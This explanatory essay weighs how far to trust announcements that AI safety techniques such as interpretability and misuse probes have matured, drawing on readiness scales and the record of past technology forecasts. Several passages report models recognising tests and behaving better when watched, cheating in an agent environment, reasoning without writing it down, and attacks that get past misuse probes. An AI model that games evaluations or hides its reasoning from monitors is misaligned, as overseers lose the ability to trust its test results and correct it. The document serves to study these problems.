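# How reliable are public declarations that an AI safety technique has matured?

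## What counts as a mature safety technique, and who declares it

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm, whether through malicious use or because a system pursues something its developers never intended. Its techniques include filters for dangerous requests, tests for deception, and tools for looking inside a model. Occasionally someone announces that one of these techniques has matured. MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability, a way of looking inside models, in its list of ten breakthrough technologies for 2026. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, set the company a goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. To judge such an announcement, a reader needs to know exactly what it claims and how often similar claims have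 come true.

A *declaration of maturity* is a public statement that a technique works in practice, or will by a stated date. *Practical maturity* means that the technique does its stated job reliably, under real conditions, for people other than its inventors. Someone can honestly declare a technique mature when it is not, because it can work exactly as its inventors report in their own laboratory and still fail for the first outsider who tries it.

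### Interpretability and its tools

Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from what happens inside it. A language model is a neural network made up of billions of numbers adjusted by training, so a programmer can't learn why it chose one word over another by reading its code. As the model processes a text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). These lists are the model's internal activity, or activations. Mechanistic interpretability, the ambitious branch of the field, tries to reverse-engineer the computations the network has learned. Amodei compares the hoped-for end product to an MRI scan.

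One obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually responds to a mix of unrelated concepts, because the network stores more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to split the neurons' activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Ideally, each feature matches one idea a person can name. Anthropic used SAEs to find over 30 million features in its mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

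A linear probe is simpler than an SAE, but it detects only a concept chosen in advance, whereas an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for. To build a probe, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, such as "this user wants help with a cyberattack", and train a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell the two apart. The classifier is a list of weights *w*. For a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, a common version averages *w·x* over all the tokens and flags the text when the average passes a threshold.

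Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. When Anthropic amplified a model's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Any such tool needs a baseline, a simpler method that it must beat to be worth using. A linear probe is a natural baseline for a detector built from SAE features. The probe's own baseline may be a second language model that reads the text and classifies it.

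### Four claims inside one announcement

"Interpretability works" can mean that a scientific result is true, that a tool beats simpler tools, that the tool is reliable enough to base a release decision on, or that it will stay reliable on stronger models. People constantly switch between these meanings, and evidence for one often provides almost no support for the next.

Even the truth of a result can be hard to establish. Researchers had taken good scores on four standard measures as a sign that SAEs recover concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested that assumption by filling key parts of some SAEs with random numbers, freezing those parts, and running the same measures. If the measures detect real learning, these versions should score far worse. One partly frozen type reconstructed the model's activity as well as a standard fully trained SAE, and fell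 only 6% short of its own trained counterpart. SAE features may still match concepts the model uses, but high scores on these measures are weak evidence that they do.

A true result can also be useless. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE-based probes with simpler ones on a large set of detection tasks. When the researchers used stronger baselines, the advantages reported in earlier papers proved illusory, and some of their own early conclusions in favour of SAEs did not hold up either. Newer designs have not obviously changed this. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a recent variant clearly outperformed older SAEs on one popular benchmark but only marginally on the 113 datasets from the 2025 study.

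Release decisions require a different kind of evidence, because they depend on what it means when a tool finds nothing. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and other teams looked for it. Several found it, some with help from interpretability tools. That is decent evidence that the tools can help find a flaw, but to clear a model for release, a developer also needs to know how often they miss one. Suppose one model in five has a serious flaw, and a scan catches 60% of flaws and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance of a flaw is still 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%. With a scan that catches 95%, it drops to about 1%. Whether 9% is tolerable depends on the stakes. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, similarly say that an error rate acceptable in a military tool that makes recommendations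 may be unacceptable in one that controls a weapon.

Durability also matters, because a monitor can become less reliable even if nobody changes it. Many developers monitor their AI agents by having another model read the agents' written reasoning, which helps only while the agents write down the reasoning that matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make this oversight possible and found many of them weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

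### The technology readiness scale, and where it fits badly

Engineers in other fields have for decades rated the maturity of a technology on a scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived the first version in 1974, with seven levels. NASA moved to nine in the 1990s, and industry and the US military adopted the scale. At level 1, a basic principle has been observed, and at level 9, a system has been proven in operation. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* attaches an exit criterion to each level, usually a document that must exist before the technology moves up.

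Misuse probes are a good test case because they have advanced further into practical use than most interpretability tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are attractive because they use activations the monitored model has already computed, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. Having a comparably capable second model read every conversation could double that cost. The right-hand column below is one reasonable placement and has no official standing.

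| TRL | NASA's definition, shortened | What it looks like for a misuse probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Simple classifiers can read concepts from a network's activations |
| 2 | Application formulated | A proposal to flag harmful requests this way |
| 3 | Proof of concept | A probe separates harmful from harmless text in a small trial |
| 4 | Validation in the laboratory | A linear probe misses 13.69% of short attack prompts |
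| 5 | Validation in a relevant environment | The same probe misses 99.13% of attacks inside very long prompts; a redesigned probe misses 3.03% |
| 6 | Prototype on full-scale, realistic problems | Tests on long prompts, many-turn conversations and disguised attacks |
| 7 | Prototype in the operational environment | A trial inside the running product |
| 8 | Completed and qualified system | Deployment in the Gemini that the public uses |
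| 9 | Proven in successful operation | A documented record of results from live use |

The jump from 13.69% to 99.13% shows why the middle rungs are needed, since no laboratory test on short prompts would have exposed the plain linear probe's weakness. That probe averages its score over the whole text, so one malicious request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of innocent code barely changes the result. The redesigned probe scores ten-token windows and keeps the highest score.

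Deployment alone would put misuse probes at about TRL 8. TRL 9 requires results from operation, and the error rates that Kramár and colleagues report come from test sets. The researchers also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. When another model rewrote attack prompts as innocent-looking stories, the redesigned probe missed 42.46% of them. A technique can therefore have a high TRL and still miss many attacks. Browne and Bailey make a similar complaint, noting that an AI system might reach TRL 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Engineers can learn more from a successful demonstration of a mechanical part, because such parts tend to fail in repeatable ways.

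The readiness scale also assumes that a technology keeps the level it has reached. *RAIL* (2026), a paper that presents an automatic classifier of AI readiness levels, reviews earlier attempts to adapt the scale to AI. One version, for machine learning, includes "switchbacks" that let a technology move back down. Safety tools seem to need these badly. A spacecraft component qualifies for a known environment, but a safety tool's environment is the model it watches, which developers replace every few months. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) acknowledges that tests of today's systems "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". *RAIL* also cites work for the European Commission in which only narrow AI applications reached high readiness. This suggests that a probe for one kind of misuse is more likely to reach high readiness than a scan meant to catch most problems.

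Unlike a rocket, an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes an example in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising the tests. When researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The suppression was only partial, so the true rate could be higher.

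Later models make the issue harder to dismiss. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in a single test environment. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the environment measured agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%.

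Tests don't always make models look better than they are, so an auditor can't simply mark every result down. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

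### Who makes the declaration

An editorial award is a judgement about importance. MIT Technology Review describes its picks as innovations "poised to make the greatest impact on our world", a prediction that gives little indication of whether anyone can use them now. Editors gain readers and a reputation for foresight, and they lose little if a pick never has that impact.

A laboratory that sets a dated goal is stating what it intends to do, which is easy to mistake for a forecast. Amodei's forecast, in the same essay as the 2027 goal, was a strong bet on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. A public goal draws recruits and investment to the field whether or not the laboratory meets it. In the essay, Amodei mentions open jobs on Anthropic's interpretability team and says the company hopes to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

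Researchers write abstracts to win readers and citations, and they tend to leave out limits. The abstract on the Gemini probes reports a successful deployment and the need for varied training data to achieve broad coverage, but the admission about adaptive attackers comes a few pages later. Self-deception matters at least as much as salesmanship. The DeepMind team writes that they have found it easy to fool themselves when doing research. Some researchers do guard against readers making too much of their results. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) published theirs in *Circuits Updates* under a notice that readers should treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

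Company announcements address customers and investors as well as scientists. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude, working on its own, improved other models' scores on public benchmarks for ten categories of bad behaviour without degrading their abilities. The result is real, but it concerns benchmarks, and a hurried reader could easily take "reliably" in the title to cover deployed systems. Fortune (2026) called a later Amodei essay a marketing message as well as a sincere warning, arguing that Anthropic's safety work also makes its models more controllable, which businesses will pay for.

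Lobbyists cite a technique's maturity as a reason for or against a law, and their interests can push them toward calling it either mature or immature. A company that wants fewer rules gains if legislators believe the safety problem is nearly solved. But Amodei uses the *immaturity* of interpretability to argue that governments should not yet require it, and should instead restrict chip exports to China to gain time and ask companies to disclose their safety practices. Speakers with an interest may still be right, but their declarations are weaker evidence if they would have made them whether or not they were true.

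### Base rates and reference classes

A reader can then check the record of similar claims. A *base rate* is the share of similar past cases that turned out a given way, and a *reference class* is the set of past cases chosen as similar enough to calculate it from. For example, the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reports that 18 of 40 programmes entered a rapid development track with immature technology, a base rate of 45%.

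Choosing which past cases to count is harder than calculating a base rate from them. Suppose a funder has collected 20 past announcements that a safety technique would be ready by a certain year, and 4 came true on time. The base rate is 20%. But the new proposal already has a working prototype, and only 6 of the 20 had one. Of those 6, 3 came true, which gives a rate of 50%. This narrower class matches the proposal more closely, but it has so few cases that one more failure would lower its rate to 43% (3 in 7), while the same failure would lower the broad rate only to 19%. The outcome also has to match what the funder wants to predict. If "came true" meant that the technique beat its baseline in a published paper, neither figure measures how often such a technique became safe to rely on for a release.

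## What became of technologies named on breakthrough lists

MIT Technology Review has named ten technologies almost every year since 2001, and the total had reached 250 by 2026, when mechanistic interpretability made the list. Although the oldest picks are a quarter of a century old, nobody seems to have scored all 250, so any base rate for their success has to come from partial counts that define success differently. A Techdirt blogger remarked in *10 Emerging Technologies That Will Change the World* (2003) that "no one ever seems to look back" at the accuracy of such lists. Duarte and Zhang (2025), in *techno-optimism and the flop*, were still urging the magazine to work out which of its picks had flopped.

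### The 2001 list

The first list, in the January 2001 issue, had four entries on software (natural-language processing, data mining, "untangling code" and digital rights management), four on hardware (robot design, microfluidics, microphotonics and flexible transistors) and two on connecting machines with people's bodies (biometrics and brain-machine interfaces). According to Fried's *Plastic chips, brain machines* (2000), David Rotman, then the magazine's deputy editor, said the editors wanted emerging technologies that "over the next five years would begin to have a major impact". This is close to a deadline, but a loose one, since a single large customer in 2006 might count as the beginning of a major impact.

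The ten technologies were also at very different stages of development when they were listed. Data mining and biometrics were already in fairly wide use, according to Fried. Speech-recognition products could take dictation or follow simple commands. Brain-machine interfaces were still laboratory experiments, in which scientists read signals from single neurons in an animal's brain and used them to move a robot.

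Rotman revisited the list in 2021. According to a summary in 3M Health Information Systems' *AI Talk* (2021), data mining and natural-language processing had thrived, flexible transistors had failed, and brain-machine interfaces had changed little since 2001.

That answers the question for four of the ten technologies, and two more are easy to judge. People now unlock their phones with a fingerprint or a face, and streaming services use digital rights management to stop subscribers copying films. Whether the other four succeeded depends on what a reader expected of them. One of the magazine's editors wrote that many observers expected microfluidics, for example, to do for biotech what the transistor did for electronics. Laboratory instruments use it, but by that standard it has failed.

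The table below scores the list under three rules, treating those last four entries as disputed. The scoring is only one reasonable reading.

| Rule | Clear successes | Rate if all disputed entries failed | Rate if all disputed entries succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten entries, wide use by now | 4 of 10 | 40% | 80% |
| Only the eight not in wide use when named | 2 of 8 | 25% | 75% |
| Those eight, with a major impact by 2006 | 1 of 8 | 13% | 63% |

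The first rule overstates the magazine's record, because data mining and biometrics had largely succeeded before the editors chose them. Natural-language processing does not count as a success under the third rule, since machines that could hold a long conversation were still many years away in 2006. Digital rights management, which Apple built into its online music store in 2003, is the only clear success left.

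Even that success is doubtful if the test is practical maturity. Fried wrote that one company aimed for encryption that lawful users would barely notice and others would find difficult to break. Media companies widely adopted such systems, but pirates kept breaking them. A technique can spread across an industry without working reliably, particularly when people are trying to defeat it.

A later judge could also rate some of the failures more favorably. Foldable phones have transistors on bendable plastic behind their screens, so the case for flexible transistors is stronger than the 2021 verdict suggests. Successes could be downgraded too. Duarte and Zhang cite Facebook's Timeline, a 2012 pick that had a large impact but only for a relatively short time.

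### Counting by sales

Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and former business professor, checked which technologies on the lists for 2001 and 2003 to 2005 (there was no 2002 list) had reached annual sales of $1 billion or $10 billion. A sales threshold leaves much less room for argument than "a major impact" does.

Funk's two slide decks give different totals, 40 technologies in one and 33 in the other. Four lists of ten make 40, so the smaller total probably reflects seven exclusions. There are reasonable grounds for excluding some entries, such as cell-phone viruses on the 2005 list, which were a threat rather than a product. The difference has only a modest effect on the success rate. If none of the seven succeeded, leaving them out multiplies the rate by 40/33, so 10% becomes about 12%.

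Using sales as the measure matters much more. "Untangling code" on the 2001 list referred partly to aspect-oriented programming, a method from Xerox's research centre that lets programmers handle similar situations throughout a program in one place. Programmers could download an early version for free, so every programmer in the world could have adopted it without generating any sales.

Sales also understate the value of public goods. The magazine picked a malaria vaccine in 2022. At $4 a dose, 200 million doses a year would bring in $800 million, which is below Funk's lower threshold no matter how many children the vaccine saves. Most of the benefit of a good AI safety technique would similarly go to people who never pay for it, so a count based on sales could record a valuable technique as a failure.

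Sales can also overstate a technology's success. "Data mining" is a broad label, and an analyst who applies it to most business software that processes data will find a very large market, even if customers did not buy the particular methods that impressed the editors in 2001.

Funk also criticised the magazine for overlooking technologies whose markets became far larger than those of its picks. A partial defence is that the magazine chooses specific technologies, as it explained in *Other People's Breakthrough Technologies* (2013), whereas a rival list from the consultants McKinsey included broad trends such as the mobile internet and the cloud. The criticism matters more to someone using the list to find the next major technology than to someone judging a declaration of maturity, who wants to know how often the named technologies succeed.

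It would be more useful to compare the winners with the technologies that the editors considered and rejected. If 30% of both groups reached wide use, a funder would learn from a technology's place on the list only that it was a plausible candidate. If 30% of the winners but only 10% of the runners-up did, the editors' choice would be quite informative. Neither Rotman's return to the 2001 list nor Funk's count includes this comparison.

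### Why some picks failed

Fábio Duarte and James Scott taught a course at MIT on the magazine's record. According to *Flipping Flops*, a notice from MIT's planning department (DUSP), the course led to an editorial in the magazine about why some of the breakthroughs failed. Three of the failures had quite different causes.

Project Loon, a 2015 pick, was Google's plan to provide internet access to remote areas from high-altitude balloons. The balloons carried real traffic, but the team couldn't get the cost low enough for a lasting business, and Google shut the project down in 2021.

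The 2005 list included "universal memory", which a company called Nantero was developing. Nantero wanted to store data in carbon nanotubes, so that one chip would be as fast as a computer's working memory and also keep its contents when the power went off. It had to learn to manufacture these chips cheaply while much larger firms kept cutting the price of ordinary memory. The chips never reached the mass market.

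Lytro sold a camera based on light-field photography, which the magazine picked in 2012. The camera recorded the direction of incoming light as well as its brightness, so its owner could refocus a picture after taking it. The refocusing worked, but the pictures had low resolution, and phone makers learned to imitate some of the effect with software. Lytro closed in 2018.

The underlying science was sound in all three cases. Nantero and Lytro competed with existing technologies that improved every year, so a demonstration that beat them at the time of the award could easily lose to them five years later. An AI safety technique faces the same risk if a simpler method, such as asking another language model to check the output, improves with each new model.

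Duarte and Zhang suggest separating a technology's form from its function. Loon's form was the balloon, and its function was to extend internet access. Other companies have continued to serve that function, most notably Starlink with its satellites. They recommend that the magazine name a functional goal alongside each pick, so that readers can later check whether the goal was met and whether something else met it first.

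People usually apply this distinction inconsistently when they score the lists. Natural-language processing generally counts as a triumph, yet today's systems depend on very large neural networks of a type that researchers introduced in 2017, so the function arrived mostly through methods that nobody had in 2001. If the 2001 list still gets credit for that success, the 2015 list should get credit for Starlink. The stricter standard, which marks Loon as a failure because balloons were not the method that succeeded, should also count against the language technology of 2001. That standard is usually the right one for a funder who is asked to support a particular technique, because the grant pays for that technique.

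Duarte and Zhang name several other flops, including phones with 3D interfaces (2010), nanomaterials that would instantly close wounds (2007) and cars that talk to one another (2015). They write that many picks never left the laboratory. But their essay looked for flops, and neither it nor the three stories above can show how often picks fail. They also don't want the magazine to pick only safe winners. A list with no failures would probably contain only technologies that had already succeeded, so readers would learn little from it.

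### Gartner's hype cycle

Since 1995, the research firm Gartner has published an annual chart that places emerging technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. A new technology attracts attention and climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then falls into a "trough of disillusionment", where, according to Gartner, early adopters report performance problems and poor returns. Eventually it climbs a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where it goes mainstream.

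If technologies really followed this curve, it would be very useful for judging declarations of maturity. People could treat excitement about a technique as a reason to wait, and expect the technique to become useful after the disappointment that followed. An AI safety technique that had just lost its reputation might even be undervalued.

However, positions on the chart partly measure opinion. Gartner estimates how confident people are in an innovation from stock market activity, media citations and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. That confidence can be badly wrong. The first chart, in 1995, put speech recognition on the plateau of productivity, which amounts to declaring it mature. The investor Michael Mullany later judged that the technology had possibly matched human listeners only around 2015, after advances in deep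 learning.

After finding no useful retrospective of Gartner's charts, Mullany wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts. In a passage that Virgin Media Business' *Reaching the plateau* (2017) quotes, Mullany wrote that "just a handful" had been identified early and then travelled even somewhat predictably along the whole curve. The four examples, about 2% of the total, were cloud computing, 3D printing, natural-language search and electronic ink.

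The 2% figure measures how many technologies followed Gartner's curve, so it shouldn't be used as a success rate. It excludes any technology that Gartner noticed late or that skipped the trough, even if everyone now uses it. Mullany found many such cases. The networking blog ipSpace.net, summarising the review in *Worth Reading* (2020), said that lots of technologies die while others make progress unnoticed.

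The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extends Mullany's work using Gartner's data and the newspaper's own calculations. It estimates that perhaps a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread adoption. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again.

These two figures give a rough success rate if the four in ten that recover from the trough are the same technologies as the fifth that complete the cycle. About half of all technologies would then enter the trough (0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5). Out of every ten, two would recover, three would stay down and five would never enter it. Many in that last group became widely used without a bust, and others may have faded before they attracted much excitement, but The Economist gives no split. The share that reached wide use is therefore somewhere between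 20% and 70%.

The two reviews also disagree about individual technologies. Mullany lists cloud computing among the few that followed the curve, while The Economist says it rose in a fairly straight line "with no euphoria and no bust". Mullany counts 3D printing as a technology that completed the cycle. The Economist mentions it among those that fell and did not come back, because people had once expected to have one at home. Factories do use 3D printers, so both verdicts are defensible, depending on what the technology was supposed to do.

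Academic work gives the curve little support. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own records of where it had placed technologies over the years, and found inconsistencies serious enough to suggest researchers should study hype with other models. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that few studies have systematically validated the curve with real-time data. Some studies have relied on web traffic or event attendance, which are poor guides to users' expectations at the time.

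If The Economist's estimate is right, a technology in the "trough of disillusionment" is more likely to stay there than to recover. Funders therefore shouldn't treat disappointment with a safety technique as a sign that it will succeed.

### What range is left

Most entries on these lists are too recent to judge conclusively. Mark Raskino of Gartner told The Irish Times that a hype cycle can last from 10 to 30 years. By 2026, only the magazine's first five lists, which contain 50 of its 250 picks, had been out for 20 years. Scoring all 250 today would count some slow successes as failures, which would understate how many of the technologies eventually succeed, though not how many succeed quickly.

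Other entries make the record look better than it should. SF Magazine's *world changing technologies in 2021* (2021) points out that eight of the ten technologies on the 2021 list already existed, including messenger RNA vaccines, which people were already receiving. But 3M's columnist wrote that year that digital contact tracing, which was also on the list, had failed to achieve its goals, partly because people didn't trust the apps. Only two entries came with an estimate of when to expect them, so nobody can say that the others are late.

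The magazine's editors don't claim much skill at forecasting. In *how to predict whats coming* (2020), they joked that if they could tell which inventions would take off, they would start a fund instead of publishing a list, and added that venture capitalists get it wrong nine times out of ten. That figure is a passing remark about investments, so it is weak evidence for a 10% base rate among technologies. A technology can reach wide use while most of the companies that tried to sell it lose money.

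Among the 2001 picks that were not yet in wide use, between 25% and 75% have succeeded, depending on how the disputed cases are counted. For Gartner's technologies, the range is 20% to 70%. The upper ends count every disputed case as a success, which is unlikely to be right, so 20% to 50% is a defensible starting range for the chance that a publicly celebrated technology eventually reaches wide use in some form.

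A declaration that an AI safety technique has matured usually concerns one particular technique, often includes a date, and implies that people can rely on the result. Each of these conditions removes some of the successes counted above. Natural-language processing missed the five-year target and did not strictly match the predicted form. Digital rights management spread on time, but determined pirates could still defeat it easily. Applying the deadline reduces the clear successes among the 2001 picks from two in eight to one in eight. Eight picks are far too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that 20% is closer to a generous estimate than to a minimum for a specific, dated claim.

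## How often dated technology forecasts came true on time

Breakthrough lists rarely give dates, so they can't show how often technologies arrive when expected. A few researchers have scored old forecasts that did give dates. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, they report success rates from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as a success.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

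In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 innovations they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had a panel score the list as the new century began.

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), describes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) how eight experts independently rated each of 100 forecasts on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good one that had come true, and a 3 meant "not yet". About 45 of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as a hit.

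About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were hits, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50%. The judges gave some of their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business. They gave their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far higher score. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation was very likely, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to arrive. The book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports that reading. Kahn and Wiener would have accepted even-money bets on these, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities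 between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list more than 83%. If so, slightly less than half of the innovations that two of the most respected forecasters of their day thought nearly certain came true on time. However, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

The main weakness of Albright's study is its lack of a baseline. Nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same list, so 45% could be an impressive score on hard questions or a poor score on easy ones. Some entries were also too vague to judge. Almost any new exercise class would satisfy "new techniques for keeping physically fit", for example, and the panel disagreed most about items like this.

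### Military technology for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar divide between fields but a much higher success rate. They took 81 statements about ground warfare from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements they felt qualified to assess.

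The judges counted a statement as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built the system and qualified it through tests (TRL 8), offered it for sale, or put it into use, even experimentally. They could also give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements on information technology, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while the 43 on physical technology, such as weapons and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

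Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets did worst, at 0.50, partly because the forecasters contradicted each other. For example, one predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted no such guns on aircraft or vehicles. The category's nine statements include two such pairs, so it could hardly have scored above 7/9, or 0.78. These pairs are too few to explain the whole gap between physical and information technology.

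Albright had suggested that the gap arose because forecasters in 1967 could already see "sustained trends of increasing capabilities and declining costs" in computing. They could predict a good deal by assuming that those trends would continue, but they had no comparable trend for human hibernation.

The 0.76 is hard to apply to declarations of maturity because the rule for a hit was generous. One qualified system anywhere in the world was enough, and a system that arrived 15 years early counted the same as one that arrived in 2020. In other respects the scoring was harsh. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became "will be available", and the judges scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti also had an interest in the result, since both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory. They concluded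 that long-term forecasts can help manage investment in long-term research.

### Stricter rules about timing

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, judged timing much more strictly than Kott and Perconti. They scored about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, and counted a forecast as a hit only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span on either side of the predicted year. For a 24-year forecast, made in 1996 for 2020, the event would have to happen between about 2013 and 2027. A weapon that first appeared in 2005 would therefore be a miss, although Kott and Perconti would count it as a hit.

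Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and longer ones only 14% of the time, according to Kott and Perconti's summary of the study. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts and found that only two, the time horizon and the forecasting method, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. The study's main weakness is that it compared forecasts that differed in many ways at once. People can extend a trend only where someone has measured one, so quantitative methods may have done better partly because they were used on easier subjects.

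Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, then led a larger study for Open Philanthropy, limited to forecasts at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team could check 435 of them and analysed 423 after removing 12 extreme cases. Under the same 30% rule, about 36% were hits. Most concerned subjects such as population or the economy, but the 128 technology forecasts had a similar hit rate, 37%.

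Looking further ahead made no clear difference to the success rate this time. The rate was 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for those 11 to 20 years ahead and 37% for longer ones. Using the same rule, the earlier study found a rate of 14% for forecasts more than ten years ahead, so the choice of documents evidently matters a great deal.

Mullins also concluded that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but the statistics don't support this. The study put the success rate of a random guess at 21% and that of expert opinion at 17%. Its test assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and only strong evidence could overturn that assumption. The lack of such evidence doesn't show that the assumption was true.

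A deeper problem is that the team treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, forecasters described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations did have them that year, but had already had them in 1972, so the team scored the forecast as 13 years off. For such reasons, Open Philanthropy advised readers not to draw "major substantive conclusions" from the study it had paid for.

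### Whether and when

Someone who predicts that a technique will be ready by 2030 can be wrong about whether it will ever work, or right about that and wrong about the date. The chance of a hit is the product of two probabilities:

P(on time) = P(it happens) × P(on time, given that it happens)

Mullins's figures allow a rough estimate of both. In the table below, "happened" means the event had taken place by the time the team checked.

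| How the forecasters worked | Happened | On time, if it happened | On time overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert opinion (58 forecasts) | 33% | 53% | 17% |
| Scenarios (128) | 50% | 63% | 31% |
| Models (107) | 59% | 65% | 38% |
| Quantitative trends (78) | 67% | 73% | 49% |
| All forecasts (423) | 56% | 64% | 36% |

Predicting things that never happened reduced the forecasters' accuracy more than getting the date wrong. Trend forecasters did best on both counts, whereas Fye and colleagues had earlier found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Mullins's result may not apply to experts in general, because nearly all of his expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. One of that report's forecasts was a lightweight rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

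Both studies found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late, but timing errors can be measured only for events that happened. In Mullins's sample, 236 events happened and 187 did not. If about half of the 236 came early, then roughly 28% of all the forecast events came early, 28% came late and 44% had not happened. The average timing error can be misleading for the same reason. In the expert forecasts, the 19 events that happened came about six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, but the other 39 events on their list had not happened.

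Some of the 187 forecasts were of quantities such as economic growth, for which "late" means little. But for technologies, leaving out the ones that never arrived hides the worst errors. A finding that forecasts have no bias therefore doesn't show that a safety technique promised for 2030 is as likely to arrive before 2030 as after it.

### Muehlhauser's doubts

Muehlhauser (2019) looked for reliable studies of this kind for *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from them. Many forecasts are too vague to score. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 did not specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Amodei's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027 also leaves "reliably" undefined. By contrast, with the right statistics, we can check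 a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000.

Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Without those probabilities, a funder can't use most of the historical record to judge how much to discount a laboratory's "we expect."

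The success rates also lack a baseline, and a forecaster can score well by predicting only easy things. Kott and Perconti cite a study of 18 forecasts about mental health care, of which 13 (72%) proved right after 30 years. Coin tosses would get nine right on average, and at least 13 right about 5% of the time. Mullins did compare forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how the guesses were modeled.

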